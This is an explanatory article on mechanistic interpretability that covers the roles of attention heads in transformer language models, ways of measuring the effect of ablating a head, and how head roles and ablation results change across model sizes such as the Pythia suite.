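# How attention-head roles change with language model size, and why the effect of removing a head can change sign

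## What is an attention head's role, and what makes a role dual?

Large language models such as GPT-2 and Llama produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Almost all of them are transformers, neural networks with components called attention heads, which move information from earlier places in a text to the place where the model is making its prediction. A small transformer has a few dozen attention heads and a large one has thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a network's behaviour to its internal parts, have found that some heads do recognisable jobs, such as copying a name. They call such a job the head's role.

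Much of this work examined one model at a time, often a small one. How researchers define a role partly determines whether the same role exists in a model a hundred times larger and whether it matters as much there.

### From tokens to predictions

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which run in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each token's vector separately. The heads and the MLP each read the vector and add their result to it. At any depth, the vector equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the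 residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some component cancels it.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the current position and multiplies it by a final matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. A token with logit z_a is e^(z_a − z_b) times as probable as a token with logit z_b, so the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits.

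Prediction loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 5% gives 3.0 nats.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

At each token position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position up to and including i. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. A softmax converts these numbers into weights A_ij that add up to 1. When A_ij is large, researchers say that the head attends from token i to token j. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix,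 W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at i:

output at i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j and W_V is the matrix that produces values.

Elhage and colleagues treat the two halves of this computation as separate circuits. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what an attended token contributes. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word and push the prediction in opposite directions, so an attention pattern alone cannot establish a head's role. Researchers also examine what the head writes and how the model's output changes after ablation, which replaces the head's contribution with zero, an average or its output on another prompt.

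The outputs of the heads in one layer add together, so a researcher can remove one head without changing the outputs of the others in that layer. The outputs of heads in later layers do change, because their queries, keys and values come from a residual stream that now lacks the removed head's contribution.

### The indirect-object task

Many experiments on head roles use the same narrow task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The prompt is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and "John" is plausible but wrong. The task suits this research because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

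The usual score is the answer margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A margin of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The margin ignores all other tokens, though, and the right name received only 49% of the total probability on average.

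Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name (with an average weight of 0.59) and raise its logit. Two heads in the final layers share the name movers' attention pattern but lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called these negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, since confident mistakes produce a high prediction loss.

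### Five kinds of head

Previous-token heads attend mostly to the token immediately before the current one, so each position receives information about its predecessor. They are among the simplest heads, and induction heads use their output.

Induction heads continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends to "sat" and raises its logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this. A previous-token head first records at the position of "sat" that "cat" came before it. The induction head's query at the second "cat" then matches the key at "sat". The paper defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, to keep memorised phrases out of the test.

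Retrieval heads attend to the answer when it is somewhere in the prompt, and raise its score. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu and colleagues (2024) identified them by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asking the model about it. A head's retrieval score rises each time the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is also the token the model is generating. In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above their cut-off of 0.1. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) adapted the retrieval score to the indirect-object task, where a retrieval head is close to what Wang and colleagues called a name mover.

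Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a token that the model is already about to predict and appears earlier in the prompt. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier components promote "love", and the copy-suppression head attends back to "love" and reduces its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The paper studies head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which is one of the two negative name movers.

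Function-vector heads carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates. If a prompt lists words with their opposites, the output of these heads encodes something like "give the opposite". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found these heads by scrambling the answers in such prompts, then restoring one head's normal output at a time to see which heads brought back the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), they summed the average outputs of the ten strongest heads and added the sum to the residual stream in prompts that contained no examples. On questions that the model could answer when given examples, average accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%.

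These labels are based on different kinds of test. A previous-token head is identified only by what it attends to, and a function-vector head by its effect on the answer, whatever it attends to. One head can pass two of the tests.

### Three meanings of "dual-role"

Researchers who describe a head as having two roles can mean quite different things.

One meaning of "dual" is that a head responds to two kinds of token. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, use the word this way for Mamba-2, a language model that is not a transformer and whose "heads" are groups of channels that share one gate. They measured how strongly each head's gate responded to four classes of token, among them newlines and the marker that opens a text, and labelled a head dual if its response passed a fixed threshold for exactly two classes. The label depends on which classes are tested, so a head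 that responded to newlines and to some untested class would count as a newline specialist. It also doesn't describe what the head does in response to those tokens.

A single transformer head can also have several roles. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to measuring line width, which it does by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also attends between the two tokens that make up a year (from 776 to 1 in 1776) and between the pieces of long words. The head's queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters for the three behaviours, which is fairly good evidence that one head does three unrelated things.

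"Dual" can also mean that a head does two tasks. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) scored every head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, both as an induction head and as a function-vector head, and compared the top 2% on each list. The lists shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five, which suggests that very few heads serve both functions. But in most of the models, the top function-vector heads also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the number of heads counted as dual depends heavily on the cut-off.

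A head can also serve two tasks by doing one thing that both need. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports a handful of "general-purpose" heads in translation models. Modifying one of these heads improved results across different language directions and linguistic problems. The paper's explanation is that the head's output contains some component that several tasks can use. Luger and colleagues tentatively suggest something similar about a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that was first noticed for picking answers to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, and multiple choice is one case of that.

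In the remaining sense of "dual", a head helps in one context and hinders in another. The standard example is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. It lowers prediction loss on ordinary web text because the copied word it suppresses is often wrong. McDougall and colleagues sampled completions from the 5% on which the head had the greatest effect, and 80% of them were cases of copy suppression. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. In the indirect-object task, however, the name the model is about to copy is the right answer, and the head still suppresses it. Removing the head therefore raises the answer margin on that task but raises the loss on ordinary text. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and whether it helps depends on whether the model's leading guess was correct.

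This last meaning is the most likely to mislead when researchers compare models. If they change the text along with the model, they can reach different conclusions about a head that does exactly the same thing in both models.

### Comparing heads across model sizes

Comparing head roles across scale requires models that differ as little as possible in anything but size. Most published models are unsuitable because developers tend to change the training data, the amount of it and the model design between releases. The Pythia suite is the main exception, and much of the evidence on head roles and size comes from it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained eight sizes of transformer on the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens for each model. They also saved 154 snapshots of every model during training, so researchers can track how a head's behaviour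 develops. Gupta and colleagues chose the suite because prediction loss depends on both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, and Pythia holds the number of tokens constant.

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Dimensions per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 48 | 64 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 144 | 64 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 128 | 256 |
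| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 | 128 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 80 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 128 |

Even here, the number of heads does not always grow with model size. The 1B model has a third as many heads as the 410M model, but each has four times as many dimensions. Removing ten heads eliminates 8% of the heads in the 1B model but less than 1% in the 12B model.

Head numbers do not carry over between models either. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the matrices of head 5 with those of head 2 would not change what the layer computes, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) sets out formally. Training starts from random numbers, so chance determines which head number ends up with which role. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability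 Research*, points out that this holds even for two models with the same design and training data. Numbering corresponds even less between models of different sizes. Layers have a head 30 in the 12B model but not in the 1B model, and layer 10 is past the middle of the 1B model but in the first third of the 12B model.

Researchers therefore have to match heads by behaviour, which works better for some heads than for others. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of several small transformers, changing only the random starting point. They matched each head in one copy to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, heads in layer 1 matched almost perfectly (a similarity of 1.0), while those in layer 5 averaged about 0.70. Many of the interesting heads are in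 the middle layers, where the matches are weaker. Yin and Steinhardt found most induction heads in the early-middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper.

Trott lists other features that two models' heads might share besides function: when in training they appear, how deep in the network they sit, which other heads they work with, and what region of weight space they occupy. Trott then measured previous-token attention in four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starting points for each. The heads emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens at every size, though somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models. Their position in the network varied much more than their timing. Trott measured only attention, so the results do not show that these heads matter equally to each model.

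Researchers who report that retrieval heads behave differently in a small model and a large one are comparing two sets of heads that passed the same test, not following individual heads as their roles change. Part of any difference may come from how well the test identifies the same mechanism at both sizes.

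## How is the effect of removing a head measured, and what does its sign mean?

Researchers measure the effect of removing a head by scoring the model with and without the head's contribution. The difference, called the harm, is positive when removal makes the model worse and negative when removal makes it better. For accuracy or the answer margin, harm is the intact model's score minus the ablated model's. For prediction loss, where lower is better, it is the ablated model's loss minus the intact model's.

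Papers differ in which score they subtract. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) defines a performance drop as above, so a positive number means damage. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) subtracts the intact score from the ablated one, so its result of +7 points for removing five heads from Pythia 1B is an improvement, or a harm of −7.

The order of subtraction is easy to correct for afterwards, but other choices, such as what replaces the head's output and which score to compare, are harder to correct for.

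### What takes the place of the head's output

Zero ablation is the simplest method. The researcher replaces the chosen head's output with zeros and runs the remaining layers as usual.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output on the test prompt with its average output over a set of reference prompts, ideally averaged at matching token positions. It takes more preparation because the researcher must first run the model on the reference prompts.

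Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt. For the indirect-object task, the researcher might run the model on a sentence with different names, store the head's output, and insert it while the model processes the original sentence.

Park and colleagues explain the difference by splitting a head's output into its average over prompts and its deviation from that average on each input. Zero ablation removes both, mean ablation removes only the deviation, and resample ablation replaces the deviation with one from another prompt. Suppose a head writes nearly the same vector for every input, and later layers rely on it. Zero ablation could then do severe damage, making the head look important, while mean ablation did almost none, and both results would be correct.

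*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. One alternative is optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

The results of mean and resample ablation depend on the reference prompts. The indirect-object task suits these methods because its sentences follow templates, so researchers can average over prompts with the same structure. Sheng and Fu (2026) note in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that even on this task, swapping the two names and changing the sentence template can make different heads look necessary.

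Park and colleagues had trouble using mean ablation on long mathematical solutions, which have no shared template. They were testing whether certain heads matter for reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. In a pilot, they mean-ablated five "reasoning" heads and, separately, five heads from the circuit of the model's predecessor. Both ablations lowered the score on AMC, a set of school competition problems, from about 60 to about 50. They judged that mean ablation did too little to distinguish the two groups, so they used zero ablation for the main experiments.

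Zero ablation separated the groups, though not in a consistent direction. Removing the reasoning heads lowered the AMC score from 66.2 to 59.0, and removing the predecessor's heads lowered it further, to 53.0. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, removing the reasoning heads lowered the score by 3.4 points, and removing the predecessor's heads didn't lower it. A larger gap between two groups doesn't show that the method measures importance more accurately. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

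### When the method changes the result

In some experiments, the choice between zero and mean ablation makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. This gap is smaller than the variation between samples of the data. Removing five random heads reduced performance by about 6%. *Beyond Importance* (2026) likewise found that the same component ranked first under both methods when GPT-2 small recalled facts. The measure it used to classify components changed in size with the method but kept its sign for the two groups it examined closely.

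Where the code inserts the zeros can matter much more. The head's output should be zeroed before W_O, which mixes the heads' outputs together. A natural mistake is to zero a slice of the attention layer's final output, which contains a piece of every head's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two methods on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The effects they measured were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

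The replacement value can also determine the sign of the harm. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. They paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted, and recorded the activation of a component (usually a single neuron) on both. If m is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original's, then replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

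λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes its information about whether the statement is true, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a component's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(4 − 0) / (3 − 5) = −4. This moves it to the false statement's side of the midpoint, but four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's activation. On the false statement, the dose is +4, which strengthens the right answer. If the model treats lower activations as evidence that a statement is false, zeroing the component hurts on true statements and helps on false ones. Setting the activation to 4 would remove the signal from both.

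Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation comes close to a dose of 0 on average, but not for every pair of statements. In resample ablation, the dose depends on which prompt supplied the replacement. When the two activations are close together, Δ is small and the dose can be very large.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

A head can affect an answer directly by writing a vector that the final matrix converts into a higher logit for some word. It can also affect the answer indirectly by writing information that later heads and MLPs use. The total effect combines the direct and indirect effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models respond to damage, uses these definitions and equates the total effect with the impact of an ablation, because components after the ablated one can change their outputs in response.

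Researchers can estimate a head's direct effect without removing the head, by rescaling its output as the model would and projecting it onto the difference between the unembedding vectors for the right and wrong answers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead swaps a component's output just before the final rescaling, so the change cannot affect any later layer. Subtracting this direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

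Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for the same purpose. They replaced a head's output with its output on another prompt, but only along a chosen path, such as the direct path from the head to the logits. In GPT-2 small, patching heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 sharply lowered the answer margin, while patching the two negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, raised it.

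Papers define "total effect" and "indirect effect" differently. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) follows causal mediation analysis, where the total effect is the change in output when the whole input changes, and the indirect effect is the part of that change that passes through one component. Under these definitions, restoring a single head's output, as Todd and colleagues did to find function-vector heads, measures an indirect effect. Under the definition in *The Hydra Effect*, the same number is the head's total effect.

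A component's direct and total effects can differ a great deal. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how DeepMind's Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions. It measured the total effects of the 45 components with the largest direct effects, 32 of them attention heads, and found that the two measures agreed only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while head 18 in layer 24 had a large total effect that came mostly from its influence on other heads. In theory, an indirect effect can cancel a direct effect, or even outweigh it and give the total effect the opposite sign.

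Gupta and colleagues calculate harm to the answer margin as the direct contribution removed by the ablation minus self-repair, the amount the rest of the model restored. If the removed heads contributed 0.5 logits and the other components restored 0.6, harm is −0.1. Removal then helps the model even though every removed head was pushing toward the right answer. This is roughly what happened in the smallest Pythia model they tested, while in the largest, most of the damage remained. Negative harm therefore doesn't establish that a head was working against the task.

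### Three results that look like a sign flip

In the simplest kind of sign change, removing heads hurts a model of one size and helps a model of another. Park and colleagues zeroed heads from circuits for trivia questions in two related reasoning models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then scored zero on all four benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 40.0 to 50.0 on AIME 2024 and from 43.3 to 50.0 on AIME 2025, but lost one to two and a half points on the other two benchmarks. This is weak evidence about the effect of size. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain is three problems, and the smaller model's zero on every benchmark suggests that the ablation broke it altogether.

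A differential can change sign while removal hurts at every size. The differential is the harm from removing a chosen set of heads minus the harm from removing equally many random heads. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented example | Harm from chosen heads (nats) | Harm from random heads (nats) | Differential (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.5 | 3.4 | −2.9 |
| Large model | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |

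Removing the chosen heads hurts both models by almost the same amount. The differential changes sign because removing random heads does severe damage to the small model and almost none to the large one. The small model's differential of −2.9 means only that the chosen heads matter less than the average random set, not that the model is better off without them.

In real data too, nearly equal differentials can come from ablations with opposite effects on the model. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) removed the top 1% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B and compared the result with removing 1% of heads at random. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, with no worked examples in the prompt, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and removing random heads lowered it by 5.1. The differential, the first drop minus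 the second, was −3.5. On ETHOS, a hate-speech test, removing the induction heads raised accuracy by 2.0 points and removing random heads lowered it by 1.4, for a differential of −3.4.

Removing random heads can greatly reduce accuracy when the model needs those heads for almost everything. Xu found this in OLMo 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on a task of predicting the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week. The five heads chosen for the task were all in the model's first layer, and removing them lowered accuracy by 80.5 points. Removing five other heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1 over ten random draws. Xu concludes that random heads from such an early layer make a poor baseline, because the layer does basic processing of the input.

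One random draw isn't enough either. In the same model, on the indirect-object task, removing Xu's initial random set of heads raised accuracy by 5 points, while removing ten sets drawn later lowered it by 6.6 points on average. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* used 1,000 random draws and tested its top five heads on different data from that used to choose them. Removing the five heads did more damage than removing the random sets, by a wide margin (p = 0.001).

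The answer margin of a single model can also turn negative after an ablation. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed the heads that attended most strongly to either the right name or the repeated, wrong name in the indirect-object task. The margin fell from +4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name became about 1.6 times as probable as the right one. The harm did not change sign, since it was large and positive at 4.47 logits, and the experiment involved only one model size.

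### Accuracy and margin can disagree

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model's most probable token is the right answer. A drop in confidence lowers it only if another token overtakes the right one, so the right answer can lose much of a large lead without any change in accuracy.

Xu observed this on the greater-than task, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and must choose a two-digit number above 32. OLMo 1B was right 99.6% of the time. Its margin, the average logit of the valid numbers minus the average logit of the invalid ones, was about 5.0. When Xu removed the five heads that attended most selectively to the starting year, the margin fell by 1.98, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. A typical valid number went from being about 150 times as likely as a typical invalid one to about 20 times as likely.

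This problem is especially likely when comparing models of different sizes. Larger models often start closer to perfect accuracy, so a loss of margin that makes a small model get many more answers wrong can leave all of a large model's answers unchanged. Someone who looked only at accuracy could wrongly conclude that the role disappears in larger models.

The margin also has limits, because it leaves out every token except the right and wrong answers. In OLMoE, a relative of OLMo that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, the right name outscored the wrong one on 99.6% of indirect-object prompts but was the top prediction on only 58.6%. The margin can fall because the right answer's logit dropped or because the wrong answer's logit rose, and readers can't tell which unless researchers report the logits separately.

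Averaging over prompts can also obscure a head's effect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) notes that a measure based on the difference between two averages can hide effects that cancel. An ablation that raises the margin by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average harm of zero. A small change in the proportions would make the average slightly positive or slightly negative. A sign change close to zero therefore deserves less weight than one between two clearly non-zero values.

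### Learning a gate for every head

Ablating heads one at a time ignores the fact that a head's effect depends on the others. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all the heads in a model together. They give each head a gate, a number G between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output before W_O, and leave the model's own parameters frozen. They then search for the gates that minimise

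−Σ log P(y | x; G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The left-hand term is the prediction loss on the task. The right-hand term uses σ⁻¹, the inverse of the logistic function, which is large for gates near 1 and strongly negative for gates near 0. Nam and colleagues cap its value. A positive λ therefore pushes gates toward 1 (open), and a negative λ pushes them toward 0 (closed). They keep this effect weak so that it mainly moves gates that the prediction loss does not constrain.

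They begin with λ = 0, then fit the gates twice from that common starting point. The fit with positive λ produces gates G⁺, and the fit with negative λ produces gates G⁻. The combination determines the label:

| Label | G⁺ | G⁻ | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Performance falls (positive harm) |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Performance rises (negative harm) |
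| Irrelevant | High | Low | Little or no change |

With only one fit, an irrelevant head would be hard to distinguish from a useful one, since its gate might end up near 1 simply because nothing pushed it down. Fitting the gates twice, once with upward pressure and once with downward pressure, identifies irrelevant heads because their gates are high in the first fit and low in the second.

Nam and colleagues tested the method on four Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 3 and 8 billion parameters (one of the 3-billion models had extra training to follow instructions). They fitted gates for each model on math, common sense and syntax questions, using ten random seeds for each combination of model and task. As a check, they switched heads on and off in order of their scores. The probability of the right text fell when they removed facilitating heads, barely changed when they removed irrelevant ones, and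 rose as they removed interfering heads, until none were left.

On syntax and common sense, about 64% of heads were irrelevant and about 26% facilitating. On mathematics, 39% were irrelevant and 53% facilitating. These proportions were very similar in all four models, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.99. Most of the models have different numbers of heads, so the correlation compares the proportion of heads in each role and can't show that corresponding heads keep the same role.

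The labels were much less stable from one random seed to another. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of the ten fits, but few received the same label every time. The table gives the percentage of heads that were facilitating in all ten:

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
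| Common sense | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 18.7 |
| Mathematics | 38.3 | 24.6 | 18.3 | 25.3 |

For each task and model, at most 1.3% of heads were interfering in every fit. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. A head labelled interfering in one fit may therefore be harmless or useful when the other gates take different values.

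The proportion of consistently facilitating heads shows no steady trend with model size. It is highest in the largest model for common sense and in the smallest for mathematics. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of size, because developers made the smaller models partly by training them to imitate larger ones.

The method identifies which heads matter but not what they do. Its results partly agree with tests for specific mechanisms, since function-vector heads received significantly higher facilitating scores than other heads. Later work has adopted the labels. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026), for example, uses them to choose which heads to adjust when a model makes overconfident errors.

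Xu uses similar labels (supporter, interferer and null) but assigns them by removing one head at a time with all the others intact. The two methods can label the same head differently and both be correct, because they remove it while the other heads are in different states.

### What a comparison across sizes has to match

To compare the harm from ablation in small and large models, researchers have to decide what counts as an equally large ablation. They can match the number of heads removed, the share of heads removed or the amount of damage, and the choice can change the result.

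Removing the same number of heads from each model is simple, but it can mean removing very different shares of each model, as with the Pythia sizes. Gupta and colleagues found that the ten strongest heads also contribute different amounts to the answer in each of those models. Models can also differ in how easily they are damaged by removing heads in general. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) removed 8, 16, 32 and 64 heads at a time from models of several families. In Qwen3, removing heads with a particular role consistently did more damage than removing random heads. In Llama 3.1, the damage levelled off by 8 heads, so larger sets could no longer distinguish one role from another. Mistral's accuracy fell sharply even when the removed heads were random.

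Matching the share of heads corrects for model size, and the proportion of heads with a given role is sometimes similar across sizes. Using the same threshold, Gupta and colleagues classed 27 heads in Pythia 1B and 389 in Pythia 12B as retrieval heads, about a fifth to a quarter of all heads in each. Their test for the indirect-object task is broader than the original because a head can also score by attending from the second mention of a name to the first. An equal share still doesn't guarantee an equal effect, partly because heads differ in width.

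The result can depend on what share of heads the researchers remove. In the Llama-3-8B experiment on BoolQ, with ten worked examples in the prompt, the differential between induction heads and random ones was −0.6 points when 1% of heads were removed and +6.6 points when 3% were removed. If a study used one share for a small model and the other for a large model, it could report a sign change caused entirely by its design.

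Removing a large share of the heads also makes it hard to find a control. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed 128, 256 or 512 heads from a reasoning model, up to about 27% of the total, and drew the random control heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. But in some late layers the chosen set contained more than half of the heads, so the control had to include some of the same heads.

To compare models at the same amount of damage, researchers can remove a different number of heads from each. Gupta and colleagues ranked the retrieval heads in each Pythia model by their direct contribution to the answer margin, then removed them in order until the lost contribution reached a fixed total. In one comparison, they interpolated between neighbouring ablations to estimate each model's result at a loss of 0.5 logits. In another, they aimed for a loss of about 0.8 logits, scaling down the last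 head's output when removing only whole heads would have missed the target. They chose these ablations using 1,000 prompts and measured the harm on 2,000 others, where the lost contribution ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 logits.

This is the fairest design for measuring how well a model withstands a given loss, but it matches only direct contributions. Two sets of heads with equal direct contributions may still differ greatly in their effects through later layers. A fixed loss of 0.5 logits is also comparable across models only if they start with similar margins, as they did here (3.95 to 5.05 logits). Researchers can't match on total harm instead, because total harm is what they want to compare.

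When Gupta and colleagues stored the heads' weights at low precision instead of removing the heads, Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B never reached the target loss of 0.5 logits of direct contribution. For those two models they had to use the largest loss available, which came from damaging 40 heads in one and 170 in the other.

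## Do attention heads change jobs as models grow?

Experiments on transformers of different sizes have found that some jobs pass from one kind of head to another, some spread over more heads, and some become narrower. Some of these results conflict, partly because some experiments measure where a head attends, others what it outputs, and others how removing it affects the model's performance.

### Which heads learn from examples in the prompt

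In few-shot in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Induction heads and function-vector heads could both contribute to this ability. Early work credited induction heads, based mostly on evidence from very small models.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two explanations in their 12 models: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and Llama 2 7B. For the induction score, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and averaged each head's attention from a token in the second copy to the one that came next in the first:

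induction score = average over i of A(r′_i → r_{i+1})

Here r_i is the i-th token of the first copy, r′_i is the same token in the second copy, and A is the attention weight. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The function-vector score is the gain from restoring one head's normal output in prompts with scrambled answers, the test that Todd and colleagues introduced:

function-vector score = P(right answer, head's output replaced) − P(right answer, head left alone)

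They scored heads on 26 tasks, then tested the effect of removing heads on 19 other tasks. This guards against choosing heads that happen to suit the test tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt then mean-ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads on each list and compared the results with ablating random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads.

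That remaining damage could have come from heads that ranked high on both lists, so they repeated the experiment with those heads protected. They spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy badly. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects. The differential for induction heads therefore shrinks towards zero as models grow, without changing sign.

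The rule spares more heads in larger models, however, because 2% of the heads is one head in Pythia 70M and about 20 in Pythia 6.9B. If few-shot learning depended on about five function-vector heads in every model, the rule would spare one of them in the smallest model and all five in the largest. Removing induction heads would then look more harmful in the smallest model for that reason alone. This can't be the whole explanation, since the gap between the two kinds of head also widened with model size in the first experiment, which had no exclusion rule.

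Larger models depend more on their function-vector heads, but those heads don't score higher on the test that identifies them. Function-vector scores were lowest in Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B, the smallest and largest models. They were highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, which have unusually wide heads for their size, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that head width may matter. Induction scores were similar at every size.

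The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement with earlier work. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with this measure on 10,000 texts. In models below 160 million parameters, removing induction heads or function-vector heads did little more damage than removing random heads. Above 345 million, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed with size. Based on the token-loss difference alone, a researcher would conclude that induction heads drive in-context learning, whereas few-shot accuracy alone would point to function-vector heads.

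Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in newer models. They trained ordinary transformers and two other designs. A depth-grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates a block of four until it reaches full depth, after which the copies train independently. A looped model runs the same block of layers more than once on each input. In all three designs at 3 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more.

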